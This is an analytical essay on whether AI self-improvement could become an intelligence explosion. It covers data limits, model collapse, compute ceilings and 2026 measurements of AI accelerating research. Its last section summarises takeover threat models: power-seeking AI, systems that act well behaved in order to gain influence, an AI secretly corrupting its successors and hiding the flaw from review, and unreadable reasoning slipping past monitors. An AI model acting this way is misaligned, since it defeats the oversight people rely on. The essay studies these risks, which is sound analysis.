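Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement about data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that much of what an AI researcher needs to know is not written down, such as which experiments are worth running and how to manage an enormous computing cluster. Workers in chip factories have similar unwritten knowledge. Reed expects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. Many such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

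Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that AI could learn to learn more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, using far less data than a self-driving car needs, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI that learned this skill in digital work might need only a little real-world data to move into other fields.

The teenager example shows that efficient learning is possible, but AI research could still take a long time to discover it. Reed's argument is also limited because AI may not need to learn the job the way people do it. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much programming, a model can produce its own problems and train on the solutions that pass. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took much longer, partly because safety limits how fast they can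 experiment on real roads. The shortage of data should therefore slow some kinds of progress much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI's ability to improve algorithms will grow much faster than its broader abilities.

### What a model can learn from itself

Companies already train models on text that other models have written. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why imitation alone gives a model no reason to get better. Suppose a model produces text with probabilities Q, and its successor, with probabilities R, trains to predict that text. The successor's average error is

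H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the text itself and D measures how far R is from Q. The successor can reduce only D, which is lowest when R equals Q. The best possible student is therefore an exact copy of its teacher.

Real training uses a finite sample, so the copy isn't exact, and the losses can add up to the model collapse described earlier. In a simple version where each model learns only from N samples of the previous model's output, each generation loses an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples, half of the original diversity is gone after 69 generations.

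Outside data can prevent this. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises research in which the outcome depends on how much real data developers keep and whether new synthetic data replaces the old data or adds to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that keeping a high enough proportion of real data is critical to stability.

In the simpler model that Zenil and colleagues use, the proportion of outside data can shrink toward zero and the original error will still vanish, provided the total correction over time is large enough. If outside data makes up a half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the error falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original size, and continues toward zero. If the proportions are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never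 falls below half its original size.

The corrections can come from a proof checker, an experiment or the rules of chess, as well as from human data. Zenil and colleagues recognise this, so their result is much narrower than a claim that language models can't improve themselves. They argue that self-improvement needs symbolic model synthesis, their term for building and testing explicit programs, theories or rules. But they count any neural network that does this, and they say that leading developers already include such methods. Their argument is strong against a model that only imitates itself, but weak against an agent that runs experiments and keeps what works.

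### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI could reach roughly human intelligence, but questions whether its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than people's. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, and more than a demonstration that it is physically possible.

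Fast growth often ends. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at about 11 billion.

Thorstad also gives evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies hired many more researchers and spent much more money.

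This is good evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β. Chip companies had to recruit and pay for every extra researcher, whereas in the model of an AI explosion the research itself produces the extra researchers. The history of chips shows how much extra labour AI would have to supply, and the argument then depends on whether AI could supply that much.

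Thorstad also objects, according to a summary of the paper, that fifty years of rapidly improving hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. Whether the gains are diminishing depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating, but Ord points out that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

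Thorstad's most convincing argument is about how long acceleration would have to last. As the population example shows, a few years of fast growth don't justify a forecast that covers many orders of magnitude. But someone who expects AI research to go ten times faster for two years and then slow down needs less evidence, because they are making a smaller claim than the singularity that Thorstad criticises.

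### Can any mind improve without limit?

In a 2007 paper, Hall asks whether a mind can reach a level of ability at which it can go on improving itself forever. Hall calls this universality, by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory. Speed is a separate matter, since a human-level AI running 1,000 times as fast could read a book in a second but might have the same ultimate limits as a person.

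There are good reasons to doubt that such a level exists. Chimpanzees learn many things, but they will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Early programs that tried to extend their own abilities, such as AM and Eurisko, eventually stopped making progress. Any efficient learner also has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, and may fail to find the right one if it is of a different kind.

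For Hall, the best counterexample is science. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways, forget things and die, but the scientific community replaces its theories and keeps learning, with no obvious upper limit. If people can build one AI as capable as a scientist, they can build a community of them. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, though it may take a whole community.

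A few centuries of scientific progress without an obvious limit don't show that there isn't one, because growth that later levels off can look unlimited early on. Science has also depended on new instruments, new experiments and growing numbers of scientists, so it isn't an example of a mind improving by thought alone. Its success is better evidence that a group can get much further than any of its members.

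Hall expected a slow takeoff, partly because early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming has turned out to be one of the things AI does best, and large teams of AI agents now look somewhat like the community Hall had in mind. So one of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff no longer holds, although testing a theory and putting it into practice still takes time.

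### Energy, chips and time

Physical limits are certain to stop exponential growth eventually, but fast exponential growth can reach even extremely high limits within decades. If AI used 1 percent of the world's electricity and doubled its use every year, it would need all of the world's electricity in less than seven years. About 16 years later it would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and 31 years after that it would need the entire output of the Sun.

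Practical limits come sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines three trends. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Spending can't grow this fast for long, since ten more years would multiply it by about 9,500. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

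People can also refuse to provide the land and power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Some knowledge takes time to gain, however much computing power there is. To find out whether a medicine slows ageing, an AI may have to wait for people to age. Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people, would not be omnipotent. They expect obstacles like these to make growth level off in an S-curve, but they don't know when.

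### A ceiling can be high or low

Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw, however intelligent the players are. Chess also has a best possible way to play, because it has finitely many positions, but chess programs are already far better than any person. Self-improvement will stop near the human level if AI research is like noughts and crosses, but it could go far beyond that level before stopping if AI research is like chess.

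There is no particular reason for self-improvement to stop at the human level. A human brain has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a person can't make a thousand copies of themselves to work on a problem. AI doesn't have these limits, but it does have others. Ord lists several places where growth might stop, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, the available training data, and flaws in the AI that started the process. Some of these limits could be much lower than those of intelligence itself. They could also be temporary, since a new kind of chip or algorithm might raise them.

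An early record of growth gives little warning of a high ceiling. The usual equation for growth that levels off is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. If A starts at 1 and k is again 1 per year, the paths are as follows:

| Years | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
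| 10 | 10 | 100 | 957 | 22,026 |

For the first four years, growth towards a ceiling of 1,000 is almost the same as growth with no ceiling. If 1 is the research ability of today's best human teams, even the lowest ceiling in the table is ten times as high. Showing that self-improvement must end therefore doesn't show that it will end close to human ability. To show that, one would have to show that a particular limit, such as a shortage of compute or data, takes effect early and that AI can't get around it.

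## How much is AI speeding up AI development now?

The growth models in the previous section depend on how much each improvement in AI speeds up further AI research. In 2026, outside evaluators and AI companies published measurements of this. The best estimate for one leading company, Anthropic, is that its models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and that AI is responsible for much of the difference. However, AI agents still did badly in a test of open-ended research.

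### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not test those models itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

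Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team was not unanimous. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

The main figure behind this judgement is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests this estimate may be lower because the main analysis understates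 Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The ratio also depends on the pace of progress before the speed-up. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. The ratio is then 1.9, but if the normal pace was 13 points a year, the speed-up relative to normal is only about 1.5. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But the scores of the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

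Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR was able to disclose where the redactions mattered. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

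Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, which is a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

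METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the increase in the pace of AI development to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

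In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that the share is below half. The disagreement is about research compute, which can grow faster even when the compute for the main training runs does not. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If research compute stays fixed, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. But a company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to give them more chips. If labour and research compute both double, the pace of progress doubles too, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent.

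One could still credit AI with the rest, since in this account AI is the reason for using more chips. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because if the speed-up needed extra chips, it will be harder to repeat when chips are scarce.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour hardly helps without extra compute. That evidence is weaker if research compute was growing faster at the same time. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

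The faster pace could hold steady or compound. If Anthropic progresses at twice its old pace for three years, it will make six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it progresses at twice the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it will make 14 years' worth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's data cover only about one year since the pace changed, which is too short to show whether it will. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted.

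### Anthropic's evidence about its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code rather than their value.

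Staff estimates have similar problems. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thinks it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. But the code figures suggest a substantial effect. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity.

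Anthropic also repeats one test with each new model. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast. The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence of how much the models have improved, because they all started from the same code.

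Another experiment gave agents more freedom. They had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a common stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

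If the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80 percent, a result of 70 percent would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while a team of AI agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies release.

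The essay also reports an attempt to measure judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model that could see how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

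The detours were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which favoured the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a quarter of all decisions were like the detours and the rest like the strong choices, a model with these two win rates would win 31 percent overall. It would win more than half only if researchers took detours in over 68 percent of their decisions. The test therefore shows that the models' judgement is improving in difficult moments, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

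Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because chips or energy run short, or because more data and compute don't produce good research judgement. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and compute determines the pace. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks its evidence points towards the second. It also says the third could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

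### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI also credits AI with speeding up its research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company advertised in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. The paper adds that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a technical document released with a model, does not mention this contribution. Weeks saved on one project don't show how much faster the company's models are improving.

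In September OpenAI published a blog post about how it uses AI to speed up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist published a separate post at the same time, warning of growing dangers and calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Two questions with no answer to look up

Most of the successes above involve a score that an agent can try to raise. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work without such a score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not find the answers online. One paper concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike any it has processed before. The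 researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to encounter errors they could not resolve.

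The research itself was poor. The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

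The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the authors later found. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. They did not falsify or hide results, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

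Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that AI had written the work. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different control software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. The study is good evidence about what agents couldn't do in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about December, because stronger models have come out since.

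Other tests found similar weaknesses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and completed five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough or borderline for a workshop but gave them low marks for novelty. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews experiments in which experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. After people carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the projects based on the researchers' ideas.

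### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

The first is that agents are good at improving a single metric, but building a leading model requires balancing many. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

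Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and somebody has to find work for them. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents. Some can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The third friction is that people decide who gets computing power, and they are unlikely to let AI systems run unsupervised experiments with billions of dollars' worth of it.

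A doubled pace at one company doesn't refute Lambert's argument. Lambert, writing early in 2026, expected the year to feel like a huge step, and the doubling would fit a one-time gain from automating engineering. The second friction now looks weaker, since thousands of agents, organised by a lead agent or shared records, have worked productively on single problems in mathematics. But a computer could check the proofs for those problems. For research with many competing aims, the NeurIPS study supports Lambert's first point.

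### Why the measurements differ

The agents that recovered 97 percent of the gap in Anthropic's experiment and the agents that failed to write a good paper both designed their own experiments. But the first group could test each idea against a fixed score and drop it if it failed, while the second had to decide what would count as an answer. How much this difference affects the overall pace depends on how much of AI development consists of raising a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic argues that most of it does, because major new ideas arrive years apart and the work in between consists of scaling things up and fixing what breaks.

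The estimates are also smaller for results than for activity. Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code, its researchers estimated a fourfold gain in output, and METR estimated that the pace of improvement had doubled. In informal polls in October, staff estimated that they were working about 12 times as fast. These numbers need not conflict. In Tadepalli's formula, four times as much labour with the same research compute makes progress only 2.1 times as fast. Some of the extra output may also be worth little. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of tests.

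Delays elsewhere reduce the gain further. If a share h of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and both Anthropic and Lambert appeal to it.

| Share of the work that doesn't speed up | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if the rest takes no time |
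|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |

Much of the disagreement is over which row describes AI research. Anthropic estimates that setting direction takes a single-digit percentage of the work. Lambert thinks the final bottleneck will be a few top researchers' intuition and the time needed to run experiments, which suggests a lower row. The share can also change. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and now has Claude check every change for bugs before it is merged.

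Anthropic's pace may also differ from the rest of the industry's. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, so applying the doubling to every company would be a mistake. The 1.4 still includes Anthropic's models, so it doesn't measure the other companies alone, and it may partly reflect how much each company tunes its models to benchmarks.

### How long will people set the direction?

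People at Anthropic still make the biggest decisions, such as which problems to work on and when to abandon an approach. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

Nobody has shown that this limit is fundamental. Within a few months, Anthropic's models got better at choosing the next step. Choosing a whole research programme is harder to learn, because the results take longer to arrive and it is often unclear which decision caused them.

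A reliable judge of research would help a great deal, since developers could then train agents to do work that it rates highly. The NeurIPS study does not show whether such a judge already exists. Its AI reviewers rejected both bad papers, but they were never given a good one, so they may reject everything. Giving them the original authors' papers as well would test this.

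## Which arguments about danger depend on unbounded improvement?

None of the main arguments about danger depends on unbounded improvement, so showing that improvement has a limit, as it almost certainly does, would not refute them. Some apply even to AI that never improves itself. Others require AI to pass a particular level of ability, improve quickly, or help build its successors, all of which can happen well below any limit. AI has already sped up research at one leading company, and nobody knows yet whether the acceleration will compound, hold steady or fade.

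*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the opposite view, treating the intelligence explosion as the foundation of the case for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. It objects that no AI has shown sustained, open-ended improvement without people. The measurements from 2026 don't show that either, only faster progress with people still involved. But the objection can defeat only arguments that depend on an explosion. The table gives the smallest capability gain each argument needs.

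| Argument | Least gain in capability it needs |
|---|---|
| People use AI to do harm | None. Present models are enough for some kinds of harm |
| An agent adopts harmful subgoals | None, if the agent already has enough skill and access |
| AI systems take power from people | AI that beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, however it came about |
| People can no longer check AI's work | A threshold: mistakes and deception get past everyone and everything that looks for them |
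| Society gradually loses control | A threshold: AI does much of the important work better than people |
| Institutions can't respond in time | Speed: AI changes faster than people can adapt their safeguards |
| A small lead becomes decisive | Speed: the leader gains a large advantage before its rivals catch up |
| A flaw passes to every successor | Recursion: at least one version helps to build the next |
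| Self-improvement leads to superintelligence | Recursion with a large total gain, which can be finite |

### Danger without self-improvement

Someone trying to break into a company's network can use a model that will never improve. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) says that a number of hacking incidents have made AI's risk to cybersecurity undeniable. If capability froze today, defenders could fix weaknesses without facing stronger attackers every year, but attackers would keep the models they already have.

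Harmful subgoals can also arise without any improvement in the models. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents built up shared tools and notes, but nobody changed the models they ran on.

The most detailed argument of this kind concerns AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI that beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It will also make plans and understand what it could achieve by gaining power over people.
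2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in harmful ways, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
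6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

None of the premises mentions self-improvement, and Carlsmith doesn't regard a sudden take-off as essential. The systems could come from ordinary research by people, and many of them together could do what no single one could. The speed of progress still affects the fifth premise, because people would have a strong reason to act after a trillion-dollar disaster, and slower progress would give them more time. Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. If slower progress halved the chance of the fifth, it would halve the whole estimate.

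### When people can no longer check the work

Oversight depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, using tools they trust. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail who sees that an AI has labelled the person "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to simple systems like this. People would find it much harder to reject a very capable AI's argument that its even more capable successor is safe. They could keep approving each step, but their approval would become a weaker and weaker check.

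An AI might also pass this threshold because its thinking becomes unreadable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI whose thoughts drift into something like a different language. Conitzer points out that safeguards that look for bad thoughts then miss them, though the AI takes over by fairly mundane means. The story requires the AI to be capable and hard to read, but it doesn't require unlimited intelligence.

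In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower way to lose control. One of the argument's two parts assumes that AI will get very good at any goal people can measure, and that much of what people care about is hard to measure. For example, police can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. People will notice such gaps between proxy and true scores throughout society, and correct the measures for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and society follows the measures instead of anyone's intentions.

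The other part concerns systems that seek influence. Training may produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems can be useful for years, but they become dangerous once society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. For example, automated forces might ignore an order from military leaders.

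Fast progress increases the danger, but Christiano is worried even if the change takes several years. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says that removing almost any single factor from the case would still leave some risk. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their debate, Christiano expects a slow take-off, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, far above the usual rate. He still gives a fast take-off about a one in three chance.

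One objection is that years of mounting trouble would give people many chances to stop. Christiano replies that people would be getting richer, that there might be no clear moment when things had gone wrong, and that countries that slowed down would fall behind. Fixing small failures well could even prevent the medium-sized failures that would have served as a warning. This explains how people could fail to act, but it doesn't show that they will. The argument is weaker for harms that are easy to see.

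### When change outruns the response

Ord's paper for Forethought gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement could be dangerous:

- It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, careful decisions within companies, and society's ability to understand and respond.
- A single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every later one.
- Each release could be such a large jump that society would never get to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.
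- The gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind would widen, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

Only deliberate corruption strictly needs recursion. The other three would apply to any equally fast progress, whatever caused it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises an extreme version of the concern about response times, warning of a system that could become superintelligent within weeks and then attack infrastructure around the world within hours. People can also respond too late when improvement is much slower. Suppose each new generation of AI defeats the existing safeguards, and new ones take a year to develop. If a generation lasts two years, the new safeguards work for the second year. If it lasts six months, the next generation replaces it before its safeguards are ready, even if each generation is only slightly better than the last.

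Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much cycle length matters, while warning that AI need not behave like uranium. In 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late, and Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes, or about 14 doublings. Without the late neutrons, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

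Lawmaking and public debate are slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress happening in a few years. If it took five years, 40 years' worth of progress at the old pace would happen while a law that needed two years was being passed. Problems that could arise during such a period include new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that use AI to hold power. An AI that does exactly what its owners want could help cause both.

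Speed also determines how much of an advantage a lead gives. If capability doubles once a year, a rival six months behind faces an AI 1.4 times as capable as its own. If it doubles every month, the AI is 64 times as capable. Two models released six months apart differ by the same factors, so faster progress makes these gaps larger and leaves less warning.

A ceiling on self-improvement weakens the argument about leads more than it weakens most of the others. A rival that keeps improving will eventually reach the same ceiling, so the leader has to use its advantage before then, for instance by stopping the rival or taking control of its chips. A few months may be enough for that if the ceiling is high, but may not be if it is low.

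*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that states hoping for such an advantage could be tempted to let a population of AIs design the next generation by themselves, even at a high risk of losing control. Conitzer models this temptation as a two-player game. Each player gains 1 from running its own programme of recursive self-improvement, but each programme causes expected damage of r to both players.

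If r is below 1, each player does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. If both go ahead, each ends up with

1 − 2r,

which is negative when r is above ½. Between ½ and 1, the players therefore race even though both would be better off if neither did. With r at ¾, each loses half a unit. If r is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

That changes if two programmes are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because any such programme either destroys everything or does no harm. With r at 1.5, a player who holds back while the other goes ahead loses 1.5, but a player who joins in loses 0.5. Both may then go ahead because each expects the other to, although neither would do it alone. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, each of whom lights candles because the other will anyway. The model is very simple, but it shows that a harmful race depends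 on what the players expect to gain and lose, and can happen even if they don't expect unlimited improvement.

### Flaws that pass to every successor

Recursion is essential to the worry about inheritance. Suppose each version of an AI builds the next, and each handover has a 2 percent chance of introducing a flaw that no later version removes. The chance that the current version has such a flaw is

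1 − 0.98ⁿ

after n handovers, which is 18 percent after 10 and 64 percent after 50. The versions don't even have to become more capable.

Review can greatly reduce the risk. If review at each handover removes an existing flaw half the time, the chance that the current version is flawed settles at about 4 percent. But these figures apply better to accidental flaws than to sabotage. An AI that deliberately corrupts its successor will try to hide the flaw, and a successor that shares its aim will help hide it, so successive reviews may miss the flaw for the same reason.

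The argument from such figures that every safeguard must eventually fail requires an endless series of versions and a chance of failure that never falls below some fixed amount. For practical purposes, though, a 64 percent chance of failure after 50 versions is bad enough.

### Explosions with a ceiling

The arguments most closely associated with an intelligence explosion don't need infinite growth either. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the best-known philosophical version. Chalmers uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than anyone, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

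1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, his term for AI far beyond human level, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision prevents it. He thinks the last two are the most likely obstacles.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence (AI++), not indefinitely. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some suitable scale, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, reaching it takes 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, as in the earlier example of an agent improving its tools,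 intelligence levels off far below that level, even though the process is also recursive.

Chalmers points out that systems might get better at programming without getting better at science, persuasion or military planning. An intelligence explosion matters to people only if greater skill at designing systems also improves abilities that affect people, or at least helps to build systems that have those abilities.

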